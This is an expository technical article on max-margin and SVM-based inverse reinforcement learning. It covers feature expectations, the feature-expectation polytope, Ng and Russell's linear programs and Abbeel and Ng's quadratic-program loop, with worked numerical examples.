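# Max-margin and ranking-SVM methods for inverse reinforcement learning, and their relation to feature-expectation matching

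## Background: linear rewards and feature expectations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in, from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes the IRL task as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". Apprenticeship learning is a related but less demanding problem, in which the goal is to find behaviour that does about as well as an expert's under an unobserved reward. Max-margin methods, which are used for both problems, look for a reward under which the expert outperforms other ways of behaving by as much as possible.

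The usual motivating example is driving. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, listed some of the things a highway driver trades off, including following distance, speed, pedestrians, lane position and how often to change lanes. Both could drive competently, but neither believed they could write down the weights that make up "driving well".

Later evidence supports them. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined published reward functions for self-driving cars. For nine of these, they could compare a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. All eight research teams that explained how they arrived at their rewards had written a weighted sum and then adjusted it by hand until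 the learned driving looked satisfactory. Nine is a small sample, but preferring a crash to staying parked is a serious error. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for catching such errors, only a manual list of eight sanity checks.

Experts can demonstrate a task even when they don't know how to program it, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) notes. Copying the expert's actions directly, without learning a reward, generalizes poorly to new situations. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot crossing a city. Learning to turn right at one intersection doesn't help the robot at an intersection the expert never visited, but a reward for fast roads with few stop signs applies throughout the city.

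### The decision process without its reward

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action), a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward R(s) for each state s. IRL starts with the demonstrations and an MDP without reward, which has all of these components except R.

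A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it can be deterministic (always the same action) or stochastic (a probability for each action). Rewards are discounted, meaning that a reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. A reward of 1 at every step therefore adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The value of a policy, V(π), is its expected discounted sum of rewards, averaged over starting states and random transitions.

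### From a linear reward to feature expectations

People who cannot state a reward exactly can often say what it depends on. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, give driving as the typical example: the speed of the car, the position of other cars, the terrain. A linear reward builds on this. The designer chooses k features, each a number between 0 and 1 that describes the state, and collects them in a vector φ(s). The reward is then

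R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

where only the weights w are unknown. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator had fifteen features, five for the car's lane (counting off-road left and off-road right) and ten for the distance to the nearest car in that lane. Features may also depend on the action taken, and nothing in the mathematics changes.

Linearity is less restrictive than it seems, because any reward is linear if every state-action pair has its own feature. However, Syed and colleagues observe that such features carry no prior knowledge about which policies are better than others. The weights need a limit on their size, because doubling them all doubles every value without changing which choices are best. Abbeel and Ng require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1.

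The value of a policy now splits into a part that depends on the weights and a part that depends on the policy. By definition,

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ) ],

where sₜ is the state at step t, the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2, … and E is the average over everything random when the agent follows π. Substitute the linear reward:

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ) ].

The weights are the same at every step and on every run, so they come out of both the sum and the average:

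V(π) = w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w · μ(π).

The vector μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] holds the policy's feature expectations. Each entry is the expected discounted sum of one feature under the policy and lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire call the name a "somewhat misleading" abbreviation because it leaves out both the summing and the discounting. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) call them expected feature counts and mention "successor features" as a synonym.

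If two policies have equal feature expectations, they have the same value under every w, because the difference between their values is w · (μ(π₁) − μ(π₂)) = 0. Conversely, if two policies have the same value under every w, their feature expectations are equal, because putting all the weight on one feature at a time shows that each entry agrees. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the values of two policies differ by at most the length of w times the distance between their feature expectations. So if μ(π) is within ε of the expert's feature expectations μE, and w has length at most 1, the value of π is within ε of the expert's. Someone who wants only to perform as well as the expert can therefore match μE without learning w, an approach called feature-expectation matching.

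The guarantee concerns value averaged over the starting states. Two policies with equal feature expectations may still do differently well from one particular start.

### One state and three actions

The geometry is visible in a problem with a single state, which the agent never leaves. At each step the agent takes action A, B or C, whose features are (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) respectively. Under weights (w₁, w₂), A earns 0 per step, B earns w₁ and C earns w₂.

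With one state there are three deterministic policies: always A, always B and always C. Always taking B collects (1,0) at every step, so its feature expectations are (1/(1−γ), 0). Multiplying all feature expectations by 1−γ removes the factor 1/(1−γ) without changing which policy is best for any given weights. Abbeel and Ng rescale in the same way when they plot their gridworld results. After rescaling, the three policies have feature expectations (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). The coordinates of any policy are then the discounted shares of time it spends on B and on C, with the remaining share spent on A.

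### Mixed policies and the polytope

A mixed policy picks one of several policies at random at the start and follows it throughout. If it picks π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, its feature expectations are λμ(π₁) + (1−λ)μ(π₂), because the expectation over the initial pick is a weighted average. Mixing always-B and always-C equally gives (½, ½), the midpoint between their feature expectations. The feature expectations achievable by mixing the three policies are exactly the points of the triangle with corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1).

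A policy that chooses between B and C with equal probability at every step also has feature expectations (½, ½). It would feel quite different to a passenger, because it switches actions about half the time, while the other policy keeps one action for the whole trip. Yet every linear reward on these features gives both policies the same value, (w₁ + w₂)/2 after rescaling. If switching matters, as Abbeel and Ng thought lane changes did, it needs its own feature and a state that records the previous action.

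In general the triangle becomes the feature-expectation polytope, which *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) defines as the convex hull of the feature expectations of all deterministic policies, meaning the set of all their weighted averages. The number of these policies is the number of actions raised to the number of states, which is too many to list in all but small problems. One of Abbeel and Ng's gridworlds, with 128 × 128 cells and four actions, has about 10^9864 deterministic policies.

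The polytope stays manageable even when there are many policies, partly because it may have few corners. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) contains a one-feature problem in which deterministic policies produce 2ᵐ different expected totals, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so the polytope is the segment from 0 to 1 and has two corners. Standard solvers can also find the polytope's furthest point in any direction w, because this means finding the best policy for an ordinary MDP with reward w · φ. With k features, some mixture of at most k + 1 policies reaches any given point of the polytope.

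A mixed policy is an odd thing to hand to a driver, who would toss a coin in the garage and then commit to one style for good. Syed and colleagues proved that one can always replace it with a single stochastic policy of equal value. The proof uses the occupancy measure x(s,a), the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. To convert a mixture:

1. Average the occupancy measures of the component policies, using the mixing probabilities as weights.
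2. In each state, choose each action with probability proportional to its averaged occupancy.

Suppose a mixture chooses between two policies with equal probability. The first makes an average of ten discounted visits to a state and always takes action a there. The second makes an average of one and always takes b. The converted policy takes a with probability 10/11 in that state. Averaging the two action probabilities would wrongly give ½, because the first policy makes most of the visits.

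The conversion works because occupancy measures satisfy linear equations in which visits to a state equal its starting probability plus γ times the flow into it from all states, including itself. An average of solutions is also a solution, and every non-negative solution is the occupancy measure of some stochastic policy. Occupancy measures therefore form a convex polytope too, a fact that *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses. Feature expectations depend on a policy only through its occupancy measure, so the conversion doesn't change them, as Zahavy and colleagues note in restating the theorem. An expert who acts at random in some states therefore still has a μE inside the feature-expectation polytope.

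### Estimating the expert's feature expectations

In practice μE has to come from demonstrations. Given m recorded trajectories, one computes the discounted sum of features along each and takes the mean:

μ̂E = (1/m) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾),

where sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the state at step t of trajectory i. One of the driving styles that Abbeel and Ng demonstrated put avoiding collisions first and preferred the right lane after that. The estimate came to 0.60 for the right lane, 0.20 for the middle, 0.13 for the left, 0.07 for off-road right and zero for collisions. The lane entries sum to one, so they read as shares of driving time.

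Recordings are finite, so the infinite inner sum has to be cut off. Stopping after H steps loses at most γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + … = γᴴ/(1−γ) from each entry. Setting this bound equal to a tolerance ε gives H = log_γ(ε(1−γ)), the cut-off Abbeel and Ng use. With γ = 0.99, an entry can reach 100, and a tolerance of ε = 0.1 requires 688 steps, or a little over a minute at their simulator's ten steps per second.

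Because features are never negative here, a truncated sum can only be too low, and recording more trajectories of the same length does not reduce this bias. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019) notes that, under discounting, a single unbiased estimate requires a complete trajectory. However, the bias shrinks geometrically as H grows, so it is rarely the main concern.

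Sampling error is the larger cost. Abbeel and Ng show that

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

trajectories are enough to bring the estimate within ε/2 of μE with probability at least 1−δ. For fifteen features, a rescaled tolerance ε(1−γ) of 0.1 and δ of 0.05, that is about 19,000 trajectories. In the driving experiment they used one, two minutes long, and the learned policies still reproduced all five demonstrated styles. The two numbers are less at odds than they look, since the bound covers the worst case and the judgement that the styles matched was made by eye, there being no true reward to score against. Noise has one further effect that matters for the geometry: μ̂E can fall outside the polytope, at a point that no policy attains.

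### Separating hyperplanes

A hyperplane is the set of points x that satisfy w · x = b for some fixed w and b; in the plane it is a line. It separates two sets of points if each set lies entirely on its own side. If one hyperplane separates two sets, infinitely many usually do. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier in machine learning, finds the one in the middle of the widest empty strip between the sets. In the triangle, the vertical lines at 0.5 and 0.9 both separate B from A and C, but the widest strip runs from 0 to 1, so the SVM's line is at 0.5. The vector w perpendicular to that line is (1,0). Used as reward weights, it gives B a reward of 1 per step and A and C nothing, though many other weights would also make B the best action. Abbeel and Ng saw that the same computation works for IRL. They put μE alone on one side and the feature expectations of rival policies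 on the other, and the direction across the strip is their guess at the expert's reward.

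## The margin as a way to choose among rewards

More than one reward can always explain an expert's behaviour. If the reward is the same in every state, such as zero everywhere, all policies have the same value, so every policy is optimal. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with noticing this first. Their paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls the problem degeneracy. It describes every reward that makes the observed policy optimal, then picks the one that separates this policy most from the others.

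### Every reward that makes a policy optimal

Suppose that the expert's policy is deterministic, that we know its action in every state, and that the reward depends only on the state. With n states, R is a column of n numbers. The policy is optimal if and only if

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

where the inequality applies to each of the n entries. The parts are:

- Pₐ, an n × n matrix. Row s holds the probability of each next state when the agent takes action a in state s.
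- P*, the same kind of matrix for the expert's own action in each state.
- (I − γP*)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. This equals I + γP* + γ²P*² + …, and its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an expert who starts in s.
- (I − γP*)⁻¹R, which multiplies those visits by the rewards. The result is V, the expert's value from each state.

Entry s of (P* − Pₐ)V is therefore how much better the expert's next state is, on average, than the next state after action a. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cevher, 2020) derives the condition from a standard fact about MDPs, that a policy is optimal exactly when taking a different action once and then returning to the policy never increases the value. The value of taking action a in state s and then following the expert is R(s) plus γ times the average of V over the next states. R(s) is the same for every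 action, so it drops out of the comparison. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Dong and Wang, 2024) notes that the policy is the only optimal one exactly when the inequality is strict for every other action.

With only one state, as in the three-policy example, all the matrices are equal and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. Suppose instead that the state records the last action, which gives three states, A, B and C, each reached by the action of the same name. If the expert always picks C, every row of P* is (0, 0, 1), and the condition reduces to R(C) ≥ R(A) and R(C) ≥ R(B). The rewards (0, 0, 1), (0, 0.9, 1), (−5, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), in the order A, B, C, all satisfy this condition. Going by the first three, the expert's choices fit an agent who cares only about C, one who barely prefers C to B, and one who only wants to avoid A.

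### Ng and Russell's linear programs

To choose among these rewards, Ng and Russell maximise

Σₛ minₐ [(P*(s) − Pₐ(s))V] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

where P*(s) and Pₐ(s) are row s of each matrix and the minimum runs over the actions that the expert does not take. The reward must satisfy the optimality condition, and no |R(s)| may exceed a limit Rmax. Up to a constant factor γ, the first term adds up the gap between the best and second-best action in each state. The second term penalises large rewards, with a strength λ that the designer sets. Without the limit, one could widen the gaps forever by doubling R. Since V is linear in R, and extra variables can stand in for the minimum and the absolute values, the whole problem is a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly.

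With Rmax = 1 and an expert who always picks C, the objective is

3 · [R(C) − max(R(A), R(B))] − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)| + |R(C)|).

For λ below 1.5 the solution is (−1, −1, 1). Between 1.5 and 3 it is (0, 0, 1), and above 3 it is zero everywhere. Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explains that there is in general a cut-off λ₀ above which the reward is zero everywhere, and that a λ just below it is sensible because it gives the simplest reward that isn't. No value of λ gives (0, 0.9, 1), so if the expert was nearly indifferent between B and C, the program cannot recover that preference.

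Ng and Russell wrote two more programs for harder cases. The first is for problems with too many states to list. It uses a linear reward with each weight between −1 and 1 and checks the gaps only at a finite sample of states. The features may be unable to express any reward other than zero that makes the policy optimal, so the program allows negative gaps but counts them double. Fischer points out that the factor of two is a rule of thumb. The second program works from recorded trajectories. It compares the expert's estimated value with the values of the policies found so far, fits new weights, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. Abbeel and Ng later used the same loop in their own search.

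Ng and Russell's main test was a 5 × 5 grid in which only the upper-right square has a reward of 1 and each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reports that the recovered reward became simpler as λ rose. The test suited the penalty term, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere, because the true reward was zero in 24 of the 25 squares. Ng and Russell also tried a continuous version on the unit square, with noisy steps of length 0.2 and a reward of 1 in a 0.2 × 0.2 corner region. The trajectory-based program, which has no such penalty, found reasonable rewards using Gaussian bumps as features.

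Average error per cell can be a misleading score in such experiments. Dong and Wang used near-identical grids to test their own method, which looks for the policy closest to the observed one among those that are optimal for some reward. On the continuous grid, given a perfect demonstration, their recovered reward differed from the true one by an average of 0.16 per cell with a 10 × 10 discretisation and 0.08 with 30 × 30. A guess of zero everywhere would have been off by only 0.04, since the rewarded region covers 4% of the square, yet their plots show that the recovered rewards had the right shape. Arora and Doshi argue against comparing rewards directly because rescaling a reward or shifting it by a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They prefer to compare the values of the resulting policies under the true reward, which is possible only in tests where the true reward is known.

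### Three meanings of "margin"

Papers on IRL use the word "margin" for at least three quantities:

- The action margin is the gap between the expert's action and the second-best action in one state, assuming that the agent follows the expert afterwards. Ng and Russell's first two programs add it up over states.
- The policy margin is the gap between the values of two whole policies, w · μE − w · μ(π). Abbeel and Ng maximise the smallest such gap over the rivals found so far, which they call t. Ng and Russell's trajectory-based program uses the sum instead.
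- The loss-scaled margin is a required gap between policies that grows with how much the rival differs from the demonstration. It belongs to the maximum margin planning of Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019) draws the contrast between this and Abbeel and Ng's margin.

The action and policy margins can differ a lot. Suppose the reward is (0, 0, 1), γ = 0.9, and the expert always picks C. Picking B once and then returning to C lowers the value by 0.9, while picking B forever lowers it by 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The policy margin can also be the smaller of the two. If the expert starts in state C, a policy that differs only by picking B in state A has the same value, because neither policy ever visits A. The policy margin between them is zero, but the action margin in A is still 0.9. The action margin therefore requires more information,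 namely what the expert would do in states it never visits.

Arora and Doshi confusingly describe Abbeel and Ng's method as minimising a margin. They mean the distance between the learner's feature expectations and the expert's, which shrinks over the search. In each round, the method chooses weights that maximise the gap in value between the expert and the policies found so far, and the next policy then narrows that gap.

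### Widening the smallest gap

Adding up the gaps has a weakness, which is that a large gap in one state can make up for a tiny one in another. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead make the smallest action margin as large as possible. For each state i and each action a that the expert doesn't take, they define the vector

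F = (P*(i) − Pₐ(i))(I − γP*)⁻¹,

so that the optimality condition becomes F · R ≥ 0 for all of these vectors. They then treat each F as a point in n-dimensional space. A reward that makes the expert optimal is a direction R such that all the points lie on one side of the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to R. There are three cases, depending on where the origin lies:

- If it lies inside the convex hull of the points, no hyperplane works.
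- If it lies on the boundary of the hull, some hyperplanes work, but each touches at least one of the points, so the expert's action ties with another one somewhere.
- If it lies outside the hull, infinitely many hyperplanes work, and some of the corresponding rewards make the expert's policy the only optimal one.

In the inside case, only constant rewards make the policy optimal. Komanduru and Honorio conclude that no nonzero reward does, but a nonzero constant reward ties all actions in any MDP. For example, suppose an agent can go to state 1, go to state 2 or toss a coin to choose between them, and it always tosses the coin. This is optimal only if the two states are equally good.

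Their method assumes a quantified form of the outside case called β-strict separability, which means that some reward whose absolute values sum to 1 makes every action margin at least β > 0. Under this assumption they minimise Σₛ |R(s)| subject to F̂ · R ≥ 1 for every state and action, where F̂ is F computed from estimated transition probabilities. This is an SVM that separates the points from the origin, with the sum of absolute values (the L1 norm) in place of the usual squared length. Finding the smallest reward whose margins are all at least 1 is equivalent to fixing the reward's size and maximising its smallest margin. In the example with the expert who always picks C, the solution is (0, 0, 1) and the largest possible β is 1.

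The main theorem is that the recovered reward still makes the expert optimal under the true transition probabilities if every entry of F̂ is within β/2 of its true value. Let ε be the largest error in any entry. For a reward of size 1, each estimated gap is then within ε of the true gap, so the reward that achieves β has estimated gaps of at least β − ε. Dividing that reward by β − ε gives one that meets the constraints, so the solution has size at most 1/(β − ε). The solution's estimated gaps are at least 1 and are off by at most ε/(β − ε), so its true gaps are nonnegative if ε ≤ β/2.

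From this Komanduru and Honorio derive how much data is enough. With k actions, at most d possible next states for any state and action, and a chance of at least α of reaching each state in one step from the start,

m ≥ 64/(αβ²) · [((d−1)γ + 1)/(1−γ)²]² · log(4nk/δ)

samples suffice with probability at least 1 − δ. The number grows with d²/β² but only with the logarithm of nk. In the boundary case β is zero, and no finite amount of data is enough.

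They tested this on random MDPs, thirty with five states and five actions and thirty with seven of each, with β around 0.0032. A run counted as a success if the expert's policy was optimal under the recovered reward and the true transitions. The SVM succeeded in nearly 100% of runs once the number of samples reached about the predicted order. Ng and Russell's linear program did far worse. Syed and Schapire's algorithm, Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL), and two probabilistic methods, Bayesian IRL and Gaussian process IRL, also did far worse on the seven-state problems. The linear program probably failed partly because maximizing a sum of gaps leaves some of them close to zero, where a small estimation error can reverse them.

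The comparison has limits. A reward of zero would always pass the success test, so the test is informative only because the SVM's constraints rule that reward out. MWAL is designed to match the expert's value, not to make the expert's action optimal in every state. All the experiments also used γ = 0.1, which makes a reward two steps away worth a hundredth of an immediate one. Even with this small γ, the bound is about 1.4 billion samples for seven states, δ = 0.05 and the largest possible α of 1/7. Raising γ to 0.9 with everything else fixed would multiply the bound by about 100,000.

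### Does a wide margin lead to the right reward?

One argument for a wide margin is that it keeps the expert ranked first despite errors in our estimates of the transition probabilities and μE. For action margins, this follows from the β/2 theorem. For policy margins, it follows from the same Cauchy–Schwarz bound as before. If the weights have length at most 1, the expert still ranks first when its lead is larger than the error in μE.

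But a wide margin only protects the expert's rank. In the example, (0, 0, 1) has a wider margin than (0, 0.9, 1) and is safer against noise, but that doesn't show whether the expert likes B. If the expert meant to pick B and picked C by mistake, a wide-margin method turns the mistake into a strong preference. Handling mistakes takes a different approach, such as Dong and Wang's search for a nearby policy. On the 5 × 5 grid, their method recovered the reward exactly with up to three wrong actions in the demonstration, and almost exactly with four. It takes a lot of computation because it tries every combination of states and replacement actions, which means about 3.2 million linear programs for four wrong states out of 25 and four actions.

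A second argument for the widest margin is that it gives a unique answer, but whether it does depends on how one measures the size of the weights. In the original three-policy example, let C be the expert and B the only rival, so that the expert's lead is w₂ − w₁. If the absolute values of the weights may sum to at most 1, the widest lead is 1, and every weight vector on the line segment from (−1, 0) to (0, 1) achieves it. The first endpoint penalises B's feature and ignores C's, while the second rewards C's feature and ignores B's. If instead the length of w may be at most 1, the only solution is in the direction (−1, 1). In general, a limit on length gives a unique answer whenever the expert can beat all the rivals by a positive amount. If two different weight vectors tied for the widest margin, their average would be shorter and have at least the same margin, so lengthening it to the limit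 would give a wider one. The uniqueness therefore comes from the round shape of the limit, not from the expert's behaviour.

Both arguments leave out the premise that matters most for learning the reward, which is that experts' true rewards tend to have wide margins and so make their choices clear-cut. Nobody has given a general reason to believe this, and plenty of skilled behaviour involves choosing between options that are nearly equally good. Ng and Russell themselves offered their selection rules as "natural heuristics". Arora and Doshi say that margin methods introduce a bias into the learned reward, and present maximum entropy methods as a response to it.

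### The margin depends on the units

The bias also depends on the units in which the designer records the features, which have nothing to do with the expert. If C is again the expert and B the only rival, the difference between their feature expectations is (0,1) − (1,0) = (−1, 1), and the weights with the widest margin point in the same direction.

If feature 1 is measured in units ten times smaller, such as millimetres instead of centimetres, B's features become (10, 0), and both the difference and the weights become (−10, 1), up to scale for the weights. Each original unit contains ten new ones, so a weight of −10 per new unit is −100 per original unit. The weights in the original units have therefore changed from (−1, 1) to (−100, 1). Scaling a feature by c multiplies its relative weight by c², because one factor of c comes from the difference between the policies and the other from converting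 back to the original units.

C remains the best of the three actions either way, so the demonstration doesn't reveal the difference. But the two weight vectors can rank new actions differently. Suppose a fourth action D has features (0.1, 1) in the original units. Its reward is 0.9 under (−1, 1), which is higher than A's reward of 0, but −9 under (−100, 1), which is lower than A's.

Requiring every feature to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't fix the units, because a designer could still express a car's speed as a fraction of the speed limit or of the car's top speed. Adding rivals sometimes makes the choice of units irrelevant. If A joins B as a rival, the widest-margin weights are (0, 1) in both sets of units, because C's lead over A is w₂, which can't exceed 1 in a vector of length 1. Ng and Russell's first program gives each state its own reward, so it has no feature units to choose. However,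 splitting one state into two identical ones would count its gap twice in the sum.

Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, extend the objection from the reward to the learned policy. They claim that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of near-expert performance holds only if the recorded scale of the features matches the true one. In their counterexample, the learned policy falls short of the expert by a small ε on one feature and matches it on the other. If the true reward gives enough weight to the first feature, the policy does arbitrarily badly relative to the expert. For example, suppose ε = 0.1, the expert's feature totals are 0 and 1, and the true weights are 100 and 1. The expert then scores 1 and the policy scores −9. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the true weights are small in the recorded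 units, but the guarantee can fail badly without that assumption.

On 10 × 10 grids with five features, Neu and Szepesvári also compared Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm with a natural gradient method, whose steps do not depend on how one parameterises the reward. They measured error as the squared difference between the learned policy's action probabilities and the expert's, weighted by how often the expert visits each state.

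| Features | Max-margin error | Natural gradient error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0473 | 0.0051 |
| Mixed by a random invertible matrix | 0.0702 | 0 |
| Perturbed by random noise | 0.2473 | 0.0163 |

The increase from 0.0473 to 0.0702 is weak evidence by itself, because the standard deviation for the original features was 0.1476. The increase under noise is larger, but it reflects wrong features as well as wrong units, because the true reward was no longer an exact weighted sum of the recorded features. The error measure also favours the gradient method, which is designed to copy the expert's actions, whereas Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is designed only to match the expert's value. But Neu and Szepesvári helped the max-margin algorithm by scoring the best policy it found in its first 100 rounds.

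## The max-margin reward search as a quadratic program

Finding a reward under which the expert outperforms every other policy would require one constraint per policy, and there are usually far too many policies to include them all. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm therefore compares the expert with a short list of policies and adds one to the list in each round, as Ng and Russell's trajectory-based program does.

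### The loop, line by line

The inputs are an MDP without reward, the features φ, the expert's feature expectations μE and a tolerance ε. Abbeel and Ng then proceed as follows:

1. Pick any policy π(0), compute its feature expectations μ(0), and set i = 1.
2. Among all weights of length at most 1, find the w(i) that makes the expert's smallest lead over the policies found so far as large as possible. Call this lead t(i).
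3. If t(i) ≤ ε, stop.
4. Solve the MDP with reward w(i) · φ(s). The optimal policy is π(i).
5. Compute the feature expectations μ(i) of the new policy, exactly or by simulation.
6. Add 1 to i and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step, where the algorithm guesses the expert's reward. Step 4 is ordinary reinforcement learning, and it usually takes most of the computing time because it involves every state. Step 4 doesn't have to be solved exactly. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (Ambainis and Lim, 2025) analyses a version in which the planner returns a nearly optimal policy, and the loop still converges if the planner's error is small compared with ε².

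The loop makes progress whenever t(i) is positive. Under w(i), every policy on the list then scores at least t(i) less than the expert. The new policy is optimal for w(i), so it scores at least as much as the expert and can't already be on the list. Adding it introduces a constraint that w(i) and t(i) don't satisfy. Each new constraint can only narrow the choice of weights, so t never rises from one round to the next.

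This argument assumes that μE lies in the feature-expectation polytope. A noisy estimate of μE may lie outside it, in which case t can never fall below the distance from the estimate to the polytope. If ε is smaller than that distance, the loop never stops unless the number of rounds is capped. Abbeel and Ng ran their driving experiments for a fixed 30 rounds.

### The program for the weights

Written out, step 2 is:

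maximise t

subject to w · μE ≥ w · μ(j) + t for every found policy j, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1,

where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of w, √(w₁² + … + wₖ²). The unknowns are t and the k weights. The constraints keep t at or below each of the expert's leads, so maximising t pushes it up to the smallest one.

The quadratic program is small, and its size does not depend on the number of states in the MDP. With 15 features and 30 policies found so far, it has 16 unknowns and 31 constraints.

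The bound on the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, prevents the max-margin reward search from being a linear program. Each constraint in a linear program limits a weighted sum of the unknowns, and a finite number of such constraints always gives a region with flat faces. The length bound gives a curved region, which is a disc in two dimensions and a ball in three. Ng and Russell limited each weight separately, which gives a box, so they could use linear programming.

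Abbeel and Ng could have done so too. Their theory assumes that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, and in two dimensions this region is a diamond with straight sides. They ran the algorithm with the bound on length instead. That bound excludes no reward that the theory allows, because the length of a vector is never more than the sum of its absolute values. With this bound, t is the distance from μE to the nearest mixture of the found policies.

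In the usual definition, a quadratic program has a quadratic objective and linear constraints, whereas here the quadratic part is in a constraint. When the largest t is positive, one can rewrite the problem in the standard form. Let v = w/t. Dividing each constraint by t gives

v · μE ≥ v · μ(j) + 1.

At the solution, w has length exactly 1, since lengthening a shorter w would raise t. So v has length 1/t, and making t as large as possible means making v as short as possible:

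minimise ½‖v‖² subject to v · μE ≥ v · μ(j) + 1 for every found policy j.

Minimizing ½‖v‖² gives the same v as minimizing ‖v‖, but the objective is smooth and solvers handle it well. The original variables are w = v/‖v‖ and t = 1/‖v‖.

The second form has no solution once the largest t is zero. If some v did satisfy the unit margins, then v/‖v‖ would be a weight vector of length 1 with a positive margin of at least 1/‖v‖. The solver therefore reports that the problem is infeasible exactly when the search has succeeded, and a program using this form must treat infeasibility as the signal to stop. As the margin approaches zero, v becomes very long. For example, a margin of 0.001 corresponds to a v of length 1,000. The first form always has a solution, because w = 0 with t = 0 satisfies every constraint.

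### The same program as a support vector machine

An SVM learns from points with labels. Give μE the label +1 and every found μ(j) the label −1. The SVM then looks for a vector v and a threshold b that

minimise ½‖v‖² subject to v · μE + b ≥ 1 and v · μ(j) + b ≤ −1 for every j.

Subtracting the second constraint from the first gives v · (μE − μ(j)) ≥ 2. Conversely, if v satisfies this for every j, then b = 1 − v · μE satisfies both original constraints. The threshold b can therefore be eliminated, leaving the unit-margin program with 2 in place of 1. Its solution is twice as long but points in the same direction, so any SVM solver can find w(i).

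The margin t is the full width of the empty strip between the expert and the found policies, and the SVM's hyperplane runs along the middle, t/2 from μE. Usually only some of the found policies lie on the edge of the strip. These are the support vectors, and removing any other found policy would leave w(i) unchanged. Standard SVM software often allows points inside the strip but penalizes them. Here the penalty has to be very high, or the solver may return weights under which a found policy scores higher than the expert.

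Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a loop in which the SVM produces a classifier that tells the expert apart from every policy found so far, and the planner then searches for a policy that this classifier labels as the expert. The loop ends when no linear classifier can separate the expert from these policies by more than ε. On this reading, w(i) distinguishes the expert from a particular list of policies but doesn't necessarily describe what the expert wants.

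The classifier can also be approximate. Ambainis and Lim replace the exact SVM step with a faster method that samples the data, and then speed up the whole loop on a quantum computer. The time per round grows with the square root of the number of features and of the number of actions, instead of in proportion to them. But it also grows much faster as ε shrinks, as 1/ε²⁵ instead of 1/ε⁸ when the planner's error is negligible. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the extra factors in their bounds come to about 10²⁶, ignoring constants and logarithms, which outweighs the savings for any realistic number of features or actions.

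### A worked run

In the three-policy example, suppose the expert spends half the time on B and half on C, so μE = (0.5, 0.5) after rescaling. The search starts from always-A, whose feature expectations are (0, 0).

| Round | Policies found | Weights w | Margin t | Best policy for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (0.707, 0.707) | 0.707 | B, tied with C |
| 2 | A, B | (0, 1) | 0.5 | C |
| 3 | A, B, C | any with w₁ = w₂ ≥ 0 | 0 | none needed |

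In round 1, the expert's lead over A is w · (0.5, 0.5). Among weights of length 1, the lead is largest when w points in the same direction as (0.5, 0.5), so w = (0.707, 0.707) and the lead is 0.707. B and C each earn 0.707 per step under these weights, and we assume the planner picks B.

In round 2, the lead over A is (w₁ + w₂)/2 and the lead over B is (w₂ − w₁)/2. Their average is w₂/2, so the smaller lead can't exceed ½. The weights (0, 1) make both leads ½, and the best policy under these weights is always-C.

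In round 3, the lead over C is (w₁ − w₂)/2, which is the negative of the lead over B. They can't both be positive, so the largest t is zero and the loop stops. In unit-margin form, the solution is v = (1, 1) in round 1, with length 1.414, and v = (0, 2) in round 2, with length 2. In round 3, no v satisfies both (v₂ − v₁)/2 ≥ 1 and (v₁ − v₂)/2 ≥ 1.

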